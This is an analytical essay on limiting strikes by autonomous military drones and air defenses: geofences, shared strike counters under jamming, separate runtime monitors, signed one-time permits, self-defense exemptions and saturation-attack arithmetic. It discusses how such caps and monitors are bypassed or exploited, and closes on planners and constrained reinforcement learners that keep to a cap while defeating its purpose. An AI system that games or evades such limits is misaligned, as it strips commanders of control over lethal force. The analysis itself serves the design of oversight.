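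The calculation doesn't cover spoofing, because the enemy chooses the size of the error, or a drone that gets completely lost. In August 2026 a decoy drone exploded in Bulgaria, which has no border with Ukraine. Bulgaria's defense minister saw no reason to think the incident was intentional, and Ukraine said that it hadn't deliberately targeted the country, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026). Whatever the cause, no practical buffer would have been wide enough. A limit on fuel or flight time would be more useful against such errors, because it works even when the drone's estimate of its position is completely wrong.

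Buffers have a military drawback, because some targets are right on the border. Russian forces repeatedly struck crossings between Ukraine and Moldova that August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2026* (2026). Even with the 81-meter buffer, a strike on a border post would need an officer's approval. That seems right, since such strikes are among the most likely to draw a neighboring country into the war.

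### Old maps, decoys and removable fences

An accurate position does not prevent a mistaken strike if the map is wrong. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet testified that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency and that his officers had got its location wrong. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left years earlier. China rejected the explanation. A drone's no-strike list can go out of date in the same way, so each list should have an expiry date, after which the drone needs approval for every strike.

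Decoys exploit the target library. A plywood tank with a heater inside may match the right shape and temperature, and it costs far less than the munition that destroys it. Under a cap, five decoys can also use up the squadron's five strikes just before the real tanks arrive. The enemy can't make the squadron exceed its cap this way, but it can choose when the drones have to start asking for permission.

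The people who operate a drone can also remove its limits. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, for years built drones that would not fly near airports and other sensitive sites. By 2017 hobbyists were sharing software that disabled the restriction. In January 2025 DJI itself used a routine software update to replace its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. In the terms used for Citigroup's controls, this changed a hard block into a soft alert.

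Soldiers under fire have a much stronger motive than hobbyists to remove a geofence that stops them from shooting back. An army can make removal harder by having brigade headquarters digitally sign each geofence and target library, so that the drone rejects any file the squadron has altered. The software that checks the signature needs the same protection, because a squadron that can replace it can load altered files.

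## Counting actions across dispersed and jammed forces

A drone can use its stored geofence and target library for a whole mission without contacting anyone. A shared strike count is harder to maintain, because every drone needs an update whenever another drone in the force fires. Armies most want autonomous weapons where jamming cuts the radio links that would carry these updates.

Suppose ten drones share a cap of 20 strikes for a mission, and jamming isolates all of them at the start. If each drone relies on the last synchronized count, which was zero, each can make 20 strikes and the force can make 200. If each has a fixed quota of two, the total can never exceed 20, but some of the permitted strikes may go unused. If three drones crash and three others find no targets, the remaining four can make only eight strikes.

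The figure of 200 assumes that each drone carries 20 munitions, which is unrealistic for small drones. But the same problem arises in a large force of single-use drones. If 200 of them share a cap of 20 attacks, letting each drone rely on the last count it received allows 200 attacks, while a quota system leaves 180 drones without permission to attack. In the border squadron, which has 40 drones and a cap of five strikes an hour, quotas would leave 35 drones without permission.

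Relying on the last count also means that jamming lets the force make more strikes than the limit allows, just when its commanders can see the least. If the ten drones had used 15 of their 20 shared strikes before losing contact, each could still make five more, for a total of 65.

### Why better software can't remove the trade-off

Engineers call a failure that splits a network into groups unable to exchange messages a partition. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, prove that during a partition no system can both answer every request and keep every answer consistent with the latest data. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove a version for spending limits on AI agents. Their argument works equally well for two drones:

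1. One strike remains under the cap, and jamming separates drones A and B.
2. Suppose only A finds a target. If the rules let an isolated drone use the remaining strike, A fires.
3. Suppose instead that only B finds a target. By the same rule, B fires.
4. Now suppose both find targets. A has exactly the information it had in step 2, and B has what it had in step 3, so both fire and the force exceeds its cap.

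Isolated drones can fire without breaking the cap only if each strike is assigned to a specific drone before the jamming starts. If drones A and B instead choose at random, each firing with a probability of one half, both will fire in a quarter of such cases. Clocks don't solve the problem either, as Gilbert and Lynch show, because A can't learn from a clock whether B has fired.

### Quotas that drones can lend

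Database engineers have a method for dividing a limit in advance and moving the shares around later. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, call it a bounded counter. Each copy of a database holds some of the remaining allowance as "rights", and it can transfer them to other copies. For a drone, the calculation would be:

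rights held = initial quota + rights received − rights given away − strikes made

A drone always has a complete record of the rights it has used and given away, because only that drone can use them or give them away. If it hasn't heard about a loan from another drone, it underestimates how many rights it has, which is safe.

Balegas and colleagues tested the method across three data centers, starting from an allowance of 6,000. Ordinary counters checked a total that could be out of date before subtracting from it. They overshot the limit, by more as the number of users grew, while the bounded counter never did. The network was working normally during the tests, so a force that relies on the last count it received could exceed its cap even without jamming.

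Suppose four of the ten drones find five targets each. With working links, they can borrow 12 permissions from the other six and make all 20 strikes. If jamming splits the force into two groups of five, with all four drones in the same group, they have only ten permissions between them and the fifth drone, so they can make only ten strikes. Permissions have to be lent before the links fail. In Balegas and colleagues' design, a copy that is running low therefore requests more in the background, and no copy gives away more than half of what it has left.

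### Quotas that expire or shrink

When headquarters lends strike permissions to drones, it still has to decide what to do if one goes silent. Suppose the force is limited to 20 strikes, and headquarters assumes that drone 7 has crashed and gives its two permissions to drone 8. If drone 7 was only jammed, it can still make its two strikes, and the force can make 22. Zhu and Wang prove that a timeout can never justify reclaiming permissions this way, because headquarters can't tell from silence whether an action never happened or its report got lost.

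When permissions expire, a force can recover from losing a drone more easily under a rate limit than under a mission total. If drone 7 can't fire after 14:00, headquarters can be sure soon afterward that it won't use its two permissions later, but the drone may already have used them. Under a cap of 20 strikes for the whole mission, headquarters therefore has to count both as used until it recovers the drone's log. Under a cap of 20 in any hour, it can reissue them shortly after 15:00, because any strike drone 7 made is by then more than an hour old.

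A quota can also shrink the longer a drone is out of contact. One of a drone's two permissions might lapse after 15 minutes without contact and the other after 45, which limits what it can do on old information. This doesn't justify a larger starting quota, because all ten drones could use their full quotas in the first minute.

| Rule for a cap of 20 | Most strikes if all ten drones are isolated from the start | Main drawback |
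|---|---|---|
| Rely on the last count | 200 | Jamming raises the limit |
| Ask headquarters before each strike | 0 | Jamming stops all strikes |
| Fixed quota of two | 20 | Permissions stay with drones that crash or find nothing |
| Quotas that drones can lend | 20 | Lending stops when the links fail |
| Quotas that expire or shrink | 20 | Long jamming leaves the force with none |
| One permission each, ten held at headquarters | 10 | Half the cap needs a radio link |

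Lending and expiry work well together, and most forces would probably want both. A reserve at headquarters makes sense when commanders don't know where targets will appear.

### Where the check should sit

The mission planner, the software that chooses targets and routes, should have access to the strike count so that it can save the remaining strikes for the most important targets. But it is also the most complicated software on board and the part engineers change most often, so a bug or an update could make it skip the check against the limit. The trading firm Knight Capital had a position limit but had never connected it to a system that could stop orders.

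A separate monitor between the planner and the weapon is safer. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe one, the ethical governor, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. After it blocks an attack, it notifies the planner, which can then replan, and advises the operator.

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks for danger and can hand control to a simpler, safer controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over with a preset roll and pull-up. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws, according to *Certified Control* (2021). In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance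 of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used runtime checks to prevent collisions among simulated F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

A strike cap is a fairly easy case for this approach because the backup for a weapon usually only has to withhold release, whereas an aircraft's backup controller has to keep it flying. The backup must act before the action becomes irreversible, so the monitor should record each strike in permanent memory before it allows the weapon to fire. If the power fails between the two steps, the drone loses one strike from its allowance without having fired. If the monitor instead recorded the strike after firing, the same failure could leave the drone with no record of it.

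*Certified Control* requires that a trusted monitor be properly isolated and that its check be sufficient to ensure safety. For a drone, isolation means that the planner can't alter the monitor's memory and can't fire the weapon except through the monitor.

The check is hardest to bypass in the release hardware, where a small circuit can block firing once the count reaches zero. On a single-use drone, the circuit would control the fuze. But the circuit can't distinguish a tank from a truck or locate the border. The army should therefore put the count of weapon releases in the hardware and leave rules about targets and places to the monitor.

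### Permissive action links and signed permits

The permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, is a precedent for locks that only a distant authority can open. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue or pressured American troops among the people it guards against, but the original concern was America's allies. By one account, inspectors in Europe found an allied aircraft ready to take off with usable American nuclear weapons, guarded by one young American with a carbine.

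The earliest locks took a three-digit combination. Later ones disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and designers buried them deep inside the weapon so that nobody could easily bypass them. Some accepted several codes, which let one transmission unlock a chosen group of weapons.

According to the Naval Submarine League, American ballistic missile submarines had no permissive action links and relied on crew procedures in which missile personnel had to hear two separate announcements of the order. Submarines are hard to reach by radio, so a lock that needed an outside code could have left them unable to fire. Jammed drones are also hard to reach, but they have no crew to follow such procedures.

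A lock also works only if people keep its code secret. According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000. Bellovin argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the story confuses permissive action links with "use control systems", a different kind of lock. But if the story is true, that code would have made either kind useless.

A cap needs permits that work only once, because a lock like those on nuclear weapons doesn't count releases after it is opened. Headquarters could sign a short digital message, marked with a serial number, that authorizes drone 7 to make one release before 14:00. The release hardware would check the signature, mark the number as used and then allow the shot. It could do this without a radio link if the drone received its permits before takeoff. Each permit has to name a drone, because otherwise two isolated drones could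 use copies of the same permit. With public-key signatures, an enemy who captured a drone could read its permits but couldn't create new ones.

### What a proof can cover

Engineers can prove that such a counter respects its cap. For the ten drones, the proof starts from an equation:

permissions held + permissions in transit + strikes made = 20

A strike moves one unit from "held" to "made". A loan moves units from "held" to "in transit" and, when it arrives, back to "held". No step changes the total, and the software never lets any of the three numbers fall below zero, so the force can't make more than 20 strikes. Expired permissions only reduce the number available.

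Balegas and colleagues checked their counter with a formal specification tool, which found no violation in any case it generated. Zhu and Wang prove their results in general, but only under stated assumptions, such as that memory survives a crash and that no action bypasses the checkpoint. They also require a separate proof that the real software matches their model. If a drone's count reset to two after every restart, the force could exceed its cap even though the proof was correct.

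A proof about the counter also does not show that its inputs are true. If the cap covers only strikes across the border and an enemy spoofs the drones' positions, the counter could work as proven and still record zero strikes while the drones hit ten targets on the far side. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design by Costello and Xu for naval aircraft that monitors the inputs as well as the controller. Such a monitor can detect when sensors disagree, but it may miss an error they all share.

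Engineers also can't prove that the target-recognition software is correct. Complete verification of realistic systems with learned components remains out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). A cap on all weapon releases doesn't depend on that software.

### Updates and clocks

Suppose headquarters cuts the cap from 20 to 10 at 14:05, but the drones hold permits that are valid until 15:00. Drones in contact with headquarters can switch at once. If each permit carries the number of the order that authorized it, their hardware can reject permits from the old order. Isolated drones haven't received the new order, so they can keep using their old permits for another 55 minutes. Longer permits keep a jammed force useful for longer, but they also delay cuts to the cap, so permits should be shorter for missions that are more likely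 to cause escalation.

A software update shouldn't erase the list of used serial numbers, so the hardware should store the list where updates can't overwrite it.

Because permits expire, an enemy could cancel them by setting a drone's clock forward or extend them by setting it back. Many drones take the time from satellite signals, which an enemy can spoof. But an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, so a drone can keep its own time during a mission and reject any satellite correction too large for drift to explain. To allow for this drift, headquarters should wait a few seconds after a permit expires before reissuing it.

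### Allies with separate counts

If three allied armies each cap their drones at 20 strikes, the coalition can make 60, and the enemy may see them all as coming from a single force. The allies could instead divide one cap of 20 into shares of, say, 10, 6 and 4. This doesn't require them to exchange live data or use the same software, so it is practical even for allies who don't fully trust each other. But one army may use up its share while another still has strikes left, and transferring strikes between them might need approval from both governments.

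Allied armies also need a rule for joint strikes, in which one army's drone finds the target and another's fires. Counting the strike against the limit of the army that releases the weapon is simplest, because its hardware already counts the release.

### Commanders who raise the cap

None of these measures stops those who control a cap from changing it. An Israeli order of October 8, 2023, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, according to a *New York Times* investigation described in Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. The military reportedly removed the limit two days later, letting officers approve as many strikes as they considered lawful. The Israeli military confirmed that its rules for approving strikes had changed after the Hamas attack and said its forces had consistently followed the law.

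That order limited the danger to civilians rather than the actions of autonomous weapons, but military sources told the newspaper that it was meant to restrict the number of daily strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, worried that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota of permissible deaths. The case is a discouraging precedent for action caps, because the limit reportedly lasted only two days in the kind of emergency it was written for.

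Cryptography can at least restrict who can raise a cap. The release hardware could require signatures from two officers, one of them outside the unit, and record every increase. The squadron's commander then couldn't panic and raise the cap from five strikes to fifty alone. But a justified increase might not get through the jamming in time. An army could reduce this risk by loading extra permits before takeoff and locking them with a code that only brigade headquarters holds. A short code is easier to get through jamming than a series of new permits, and the locked permits would still expire if nobody used them.

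## Self-defense exemptions and saturation attacks

Locked permits are useful only if someone has time to unlock them. A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defense can engage in the time it has, and may leave only a few seconds for each incoming missile. If a cap covered interceptions, the defender could then lose ships, bases and lives.

The usual answer is a self-defense exemption, which leaves defensive engagements out of the cap. This works well for shooting down missiles. But "self-defense" can also mean bombing the launcher, attacking a force that seems about to fire, or doing either for an ally, and a cap that exempts all of these limits very little.

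### Weapons that already fire without approval

Air defenders were handing parts of the job to computers by the late 1950s. The American SAGE network combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed its operators which defenses could reach each target, according to CNAS (2021). It could later send updates to the weapons without a person in between.

The US Navy built Aegis to protect its aircraft carriers from large raids by Soviet anti-ship missiles, as Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and cuts the time from detection to firing to seconds. The Department of Defense says operators still select the weapon, although the system also has automatic modes.

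The Phalanx gun can search for a target, track it, fire at it and check whether it has been destroyed, on its own. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of firing, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). A cap should therefore count its engagements rather than its rounds. The current version can also engage helicopters and small boats, so an exemption for everything Phalanx does would cover some attacks on people.

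The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) explains that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to direct each step. The automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision.

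After the first friendly-fire shootdown of 2003, Patriot commanders improvised a safeguard. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy jet.

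A cap could fail in the same way if raising it from five to fifty immediately released every queued engagement. An officer who only wanted to be prepared would then start the shooting. Raising a cap and releasing a weapon should be separate commands.

### One officer and sixty missiles

Suppose 60 missiles arrive over three minutes, one every three seconds, and one officer must approve each interception. If each approval takes her 20 seconds, she can approve nine in that time. The other 51 get through unless something other than an interceptor stops them.

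A small allowance barely helps. If the first five interceptions need no approval, the defense uses them up within 15 seconds, and the officer has time to approve eight more, for a total of 13. Adding approvers helps much more. Seven working in parallel could clear all 60, provided that no two review the same missile. Faster review helps less, since one officer taking five seconds per missile would clear only 36.

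Early warning can also solve the problem. Sixty reviews take 20 minutes and the attack lasts three, so the officer has to start 17 minutes before the first missile arrives. A drone at 150 kilometers an hour covers about 43 kilometers in that time, and a chain of ground sensors could detect it that far out. A missile at 900 kilometers an hour covers 255 kilometers, and if it flies low, a ship's own radar can't detect it until it comes over the horizon, a minute or two before impact. One careful officer may therefore be enough against slow drones, but she would start far too late against low-flying missiles.

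She could instead approve firing on the whole raid with one decision. That is quick, but she would be judging only whether an attack is under way, without checking whether any of the 60 tracks is an airliner.

### What blocked interceptions cost

The naval analyst Wayne Hughes developed a simple way to estimate the damage. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the number of ships that fleet *B* loses to one salvo from fleet *A* as

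Δ*B* = (*αA* − *b*₃*B*) / *b*₁

*A* is the number of attacking ships and *B* is the number of defending ships. Each attacking ship fires *α* well-aimed missiles, each defending ship stops *b*₃ of them, and *b*₁ hits put one defending ship out of action. If the formula gives a negative loss, the defending fleet loses no ships, and its losses can't exceed *B*.

Cowden's *Distributed Maritime Operations* gives an example with six ships on each side. Each attacker fires eight missiles, 48 in total. Each defender can stop six: two with long-range missiles, two with close-range weapons, one by jamming and one with a decoy. The defenders stop 36, and the other 12 hit. The example assumes 2.64 hits per ship lost, so the defending fleet loses 12 / 2.64 = 4.55 ships.

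A cap on interceptions would affect only the missiles that the fleet shoots down, which is up to four per ship or 24 in all. It needn't cover jammers and decoys. If the cap is *C* and nobody has time to approve more, the equation becomes

Δ*B* = (*αA* − 2*B* − min(4*B*, *C*)) / *b*₁

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

| Interceptions allowed | Ships lost to 36 missiles | Ships lost to 48 missiles |
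|---|---|---|
| 24 (no effective cap) | 0 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6 (all) |
| 12 | 4.5 | 6 (all) |
| 5 | 6 (all) | 6 (all) |

With a cap of 12, an attack that the fleet would otherwise have stopped completely does as much damage as an attack a third larger would do without the cap. Adding ships doesn't fix this, because the cap is a fixed total for the whole fleet. A seventh ship would bring its own jammer and decoys but wouldn't allow the fleet any more shots. Hughes models poor readiness differently, with a multiplier between 0 and 1 that reduces every ship's defenses, so a larger fleet still stops more missiles.

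Real defenses let some weapons through even before they are saturated, whereas the equation assumes that they stop everything until that point and nothing afterward. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, gave a rule of thumb that 10 percent get through, according to Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026). At that rate, each interception the cap blocks leads to an average of 0.9 extra hits instead of one, so the cap still does nearly as much harm as the equation implies.

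Hughes also cautioned that no model can predict a battle, because nobody knows the inputs beforehand. The equation is more reliable for comparing a fleet with and without a cap than for predicting how many ships it would lose in either case.

### How large recent attacks have been

An attack with sixty weapons would be modest today. Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024, about 200 ballistic missiles that October, and more than 500 during the twelve-day war in June 2025.

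On February 28, 2026, the first day of its war with the United States and Israel, Iran launched about 350 ballistic missiles, 10 cruise missiles and 550 drones at targets across the region (Hilotin, *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast*, 2026). The newspaper gives no source for these counts, but figures from the countries under attack also point to a very large campaign. The United Arab Emirates alone faced 563 missiles and 2,256 drones, and Kuwait faced 369 missiles and 852 drones (Long War Journal, *Iran's war against regional states*, 2026). By June, the Gulf states said they had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026).

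For the first six days, the Emirates reported stopping about 93 percent of incoming weapons, Qatar 89 percent and Bahrain 76 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *GCC Defenses Blaze as 2,000+ Iranian Missiles, 1500 Drones Shot Down* (2026). Qatar stopped 97 percent of the missiles but only 72 percent of the drones. Nearly three-quarters of the Gulf states' interceptions in that period came in the first 72 hours, so a daily allowance based on the six-day average would have been too small at the start.

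The defense used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. In the first 39 days, American forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of their 2,330 most advanced Patriot interceptors, according to estimates in Small Wars Journal. At $3.9 million each, those interceptors cost between $4.1 billion and $5.6 billion. Replacements take about three and a half years to arrive.

Fighting resumed after an April ceasefire. By late July, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, and 234 to 278 of the longer-range THAAD interceptors, down from 452 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). These outside estimates have changed over time. In May, CSIS put the prewar THAAD stock at about 400, according to TWZ.

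Exempting interceptions from a cap permits a defender to shoot, but a shortage of interceptors still limits the defense. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, expects that American and allied forces may have to take more risks with interceptions.

Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine on May 13–14, 2026, its largest attack so far, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. In the week of November 22–28, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, and Ukraine stopped about 83 percent of them. It stopped 77 percent of the 1,126 jet-powered drones and 91 percent of the rest, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. These figures come from Ukraine's General Staff and include drones that jamming brought down.

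Two nights that month show how much speed matters. *Air defense downs 126 of 141 Russian drones* (Interfax-Ukraine) covers the first, and *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (UA.News, 2026) the second.

| | November 17–18 | November 28–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 141 | 140 |
| Jet-powered drones stopped | 59 of 73 (81%) | 55 of 93 (59%) |
| Other drones stopped | 67 of 68 | 46 of 47 |
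| Places hit | 7 | 27 |

The Ukrainian Air Force released both counts while some drones were still flying, so the final interception rates may be higher. But Russia hit almost four times as many places with the same number of drones, and the defenders struggled almost entirely with the fast ones. A cap that counts every incoming drone alike would not reflect this difference.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 1,567 drones of May 13–14 would need almost nine hours to review them all. Ukraine divides the work among aircraft, missile units, jamming units and mobile gun teams across the country, so no one person has to review every drone. Crews making their own decisions can evidently handle large numbers of slow drones, so the argument for letting machines fire without approval is strongest for fast weapons that arrive close together.

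### How far self-defense extends

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It includes a narrow exemption for systems that stop incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying rockets within milliseconds. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explains that US policy makes a comparable exception, sparing supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" from a special review by senior officials.

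Intercepting a projectile is the safest action to exempt because it kills nobody on the other side and gives the enemy nothing new to avenge. In the branching model of an escalating exchange, where each attack drew 1.5 replies on average, an interception would draw none.

The exemption should depend on the target rather than the weapon, and should cover only targets that are in flight, have nobody aboard and are heading for something the force protects. Software can still mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot's did, so the force should keep counting exempt interceptions. If a battery fires several interceptors at tracks that no other sensor can confirm, its software should stop firing until an officer approves. Falling debris is a smaller risk. On the night of November 28–29, it landed at 13 places in Ukraine.

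**Striking the launcher** is militarily attractive because it prevents later salvos. Hilotin reports that Iranian launches fell from 910 on the first day of the war to 85 on the fifth, and he attributes the drop to American and Israeli strikes that had destroyed 50 to 60 percent of Iran's missile launchers. The strikes probably helped, but Iran may also have been saving its weapons after an opening surge. The attacks continued, and the Emirates alone eventually faced 2,819 missiles and drones, more than Iran had fired at the whole region in those five days.

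Exempting launcher strikes brings back most of the escalation that a cap is supposed to prevent. In the branching model, every attack after the first is a reply to whoever has just fired, so all of them would qualify for the exemption. Two sides with caps of five made ten attacks in half an hour. If both exempted strikes on launchers, the total would return to 1,312.

The launcher is also usually on the enemy's territory, so the exemption would override the border rule in the cases where the rule matters. Sometimes the launcher is in a third country. According to Long War Journal, some of the attacks on Kuwait came from neighboring Iraq. Software that traced those drones to their launch site and struck back would have bombed Iraq during a war with Iran. Tracing drones is also unreliable because they can turn several times on the way. If the launcher is of a type that can carry nuclear warheads,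 the strike might look like an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces.

A launcher strike is much less urgent than an interception because destroying the launcher won't stop a missile already in flight. A two-minute review therefore does little harm unless the launcher has more missiles ready or drives away in the meantime. Those exceptions justify a fast approval channel for launcher strikes rather than a general exemption.

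**Striking a force that seems about to attack** is harder to leave to a machine, because the machine has to infer hostile intent from behavior. Commanders would still want this power because, under Hughes's equation, whoever fires first may lose nothing. If one of Cowden's fleets fires first, the other has about 1.45 ships left with about 12 missiles between them, and the first fleet can stop 36.

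Both sides can make this calculation. If Red's ships switch on their targeting radars because they fear an attack, Blue's software may treat that as proof of a Red attack. Red's software may then classify Blue's preparations as hostile. Under this exemption, either side's software could start a war without having been fired on, and no cap would apply because it would record its first salvo as defensive. Strikes launched before the other side has fired should always need human approval.

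**Defending allies** increases the number of places where an exempt action could begin. Suppose each country has a 1 percent chance of an accidental attack in a given month. A force that defends only its own country has a 1 percent chance of a false reason to strike, while one that defends nine countries has a chance of about 9 percent. The force also has less information about an ally's situation, such as whether the ally fired first.

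Shooting down missiles over an ally's cities adds little danger, and the Gulf states would have suffered far more without it. But striking launchers on an ally's behalf can bring a country into a war even if nobody has attacked it, so its government should make that decision.

### How an enemy could exploit the exemption

An enemy who knows that strikes on launchers are exempt can choose where those strikes land. It could launch one cheap drone across the border from a hospital's parking lot, or from the territory of a country it wants to draw into the war. A militia that wants two states to fight could do the same without either government's knowledge. If false radar signals are enough to trigger the response, the enemy doesn't need a drone. These tactics work because the system's response is predictable, whereas an officer might ask why anyone would launch a single drone from that location.

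Interceptions exempt from rate limits are harder to turn into an international crisis, but they can easily waste missiles. Russia mixes decoy drones into its attacks, and by July 2026 Iran was combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles as American interceptors ran short, according to *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026). A force with unlimited permission to intercept still needs a rule for which targets to use its best missiles on.

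If interceptions do count toward a cap, the enemy can launch an attack just large enough to exceed it. Cowden's uncapped fleet can stop 36 missiles, and 16 more would put all six ships out of action, so the enemy needs 52. With a cap of 12 interceptions, the fleet stops 24 and the enemy needs 40, which is 12 fewer.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Cost to the defender | What it leaves open |
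|---|---|---|
| Exempt only interceptions | Launchers may fire again while an officer decides | Misidentified aircraft, empty magazines |
| Raise the cap with confirmed incoming fire | Needs reliable confirmation during an attack | False attacks that raise the cap |
| Separate budgets for defense and counterattack | One may run out while the other goes unused | A few wrong counterattacks |
| Keep the cap's value secret | The enemy can't see the defender's restraint | Discovery by repeated probing |

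The starting point should be to exempt only interceptions. They can then happen without waiting for approval when seconds matter, while the cap still applies to attacks on people and territory. The defender may need more interceptors, because a launcher left intact can keep firing. If it would have fired ten more missiles and each takes two $3.9 million interceptors to stop, leaving it intact costs $78 million, plus any damage from missiles that get through. That is a strong reason to have an officer on duty who can approve launcher strikes quickly.

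A cap that rises with incoming fire needs a limit on how fast it rises. Suppose each side may make five attacks an hour plus *k* more for every confirmed attack it receives. If both sides follow the rule, neither can make more than 5 / (1 − *k*) attacks an hour, which is 10 if *k* is 0.5 and 25 if *k* is 0.8. Allowing one reply for each attack received (*k* = 1) is already too permissive, because each side's attacks keep raising the other's cap without limit.

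This remedy helps against a real invasion. If Red made 525 attacks in half an hour, a fixed cap would hold Blue to five, but with *k* = 0.5 Blue could make 267. Confirming attacks is difficult because a single radar isn't enough; in 2003, interference created a false missile track. An army could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor or an actual impact. Waiting for an impact would be too late for interceptions but is acceptable for counterattacks.

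Separate budgets for interceptions and counterattacks stop one from using up the other's allowance. A force might have 200 interceptions an hour and five counterattacks, so that a swarm of decoys couldn't leave it unable to strike back. The software has to count each shot against the budget for its type of target, since weapons like Phalanx can fire at both missiles and boats. An enemy could still provoke all five counterattacks, so each must also satisfy the border and target rules.

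Keeping the cap secret makes it harder for an enemy to send just enough weapons to exceed it. An enemy who knows only that the limit is between 10 and 30 interceptions has to assume it is 30 to be sure of exceeding it. But the enemy can learn the number by sending small raids and watching when the defense slows down. Withington says that after years of fighting, Russia's air defenses have largely "given up their secrets", and a fixed cap would probably be easier to discover than most of those secrets. Changing the cap often would help, although the defender's own planners would need to know each new value. Secrecy also makes a cap useless as a signal, because an adversary can't recognize restraint it doesn't know about. An army could therefore announce that its machines never strike across the border without approval, but keep its hourly caps secret.

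## Planners that obey a cap and defeat its purpose

A cap can also fail without an enemy exploiting it. The border squadron's own planning software could keep to every limit and still produce the escalation its commanders wanted to prevent. This can happen without a bug or any intent to deceive, because engineers build planners to find the best plan the rules allow, and that may be a plan the people who wrote the rules never imagined.

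### Why the best plan uses the whole limit

Suppose the planner finds eight enemy vehicles worth attacking in the next hour and scores their military value at 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Without a cap, it attacks all eight, for a total of 44. With a cap of five, it attacks the five highest-scoring vehicles, for a total of 35. It would never stop at four, because the fifth strike adds five points and the planner's objective has no penalty for a strike.

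Mathematicians call such a constraint binding. It rules out plans that would have scored higher, so the best remaining plan lies exactly on the limit. If only three vehicles were worth attacking, the planner would stop at three and the cap would not bind. The shadow price of a binding cap is how much the best score would rise if the cap were raised by one. Here it is four points, the value of the sixth vehicle.

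The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which in simpler notation is

maximize *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

Here π is the policy, the software's rule for choosing actions. *R* is its expected total reward, *C* is its expected total cost (for instance, the number of strikes) and *d* is the limit. A common method solves this by putting a price λ on each unit of cost:

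max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*)

During training, the penalty weight tends to rise while the policy exceeds the limit and fall while the policy is below it. Once the weight reaches zero, nothing in the formula favors restraint. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates the same two cases as the vehicle example, and where the constraint binds, the best policy has to be exactly at the limit.

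Trained systems follow this pattern only roughly. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares twelve training methods on nine tasks in which simulated robots incurred a cost for moving too fast or entering unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25. Under a standard method that uses such a price, the final cost was between 22 and 27 on eight of the nine tasks and over the limit on four. The researchers' own method stayed under the limit on every task, but on two it used less than a third of the limit. An army should therefore expect a good planner to use most of a binding cap, without assuming that every planner will.

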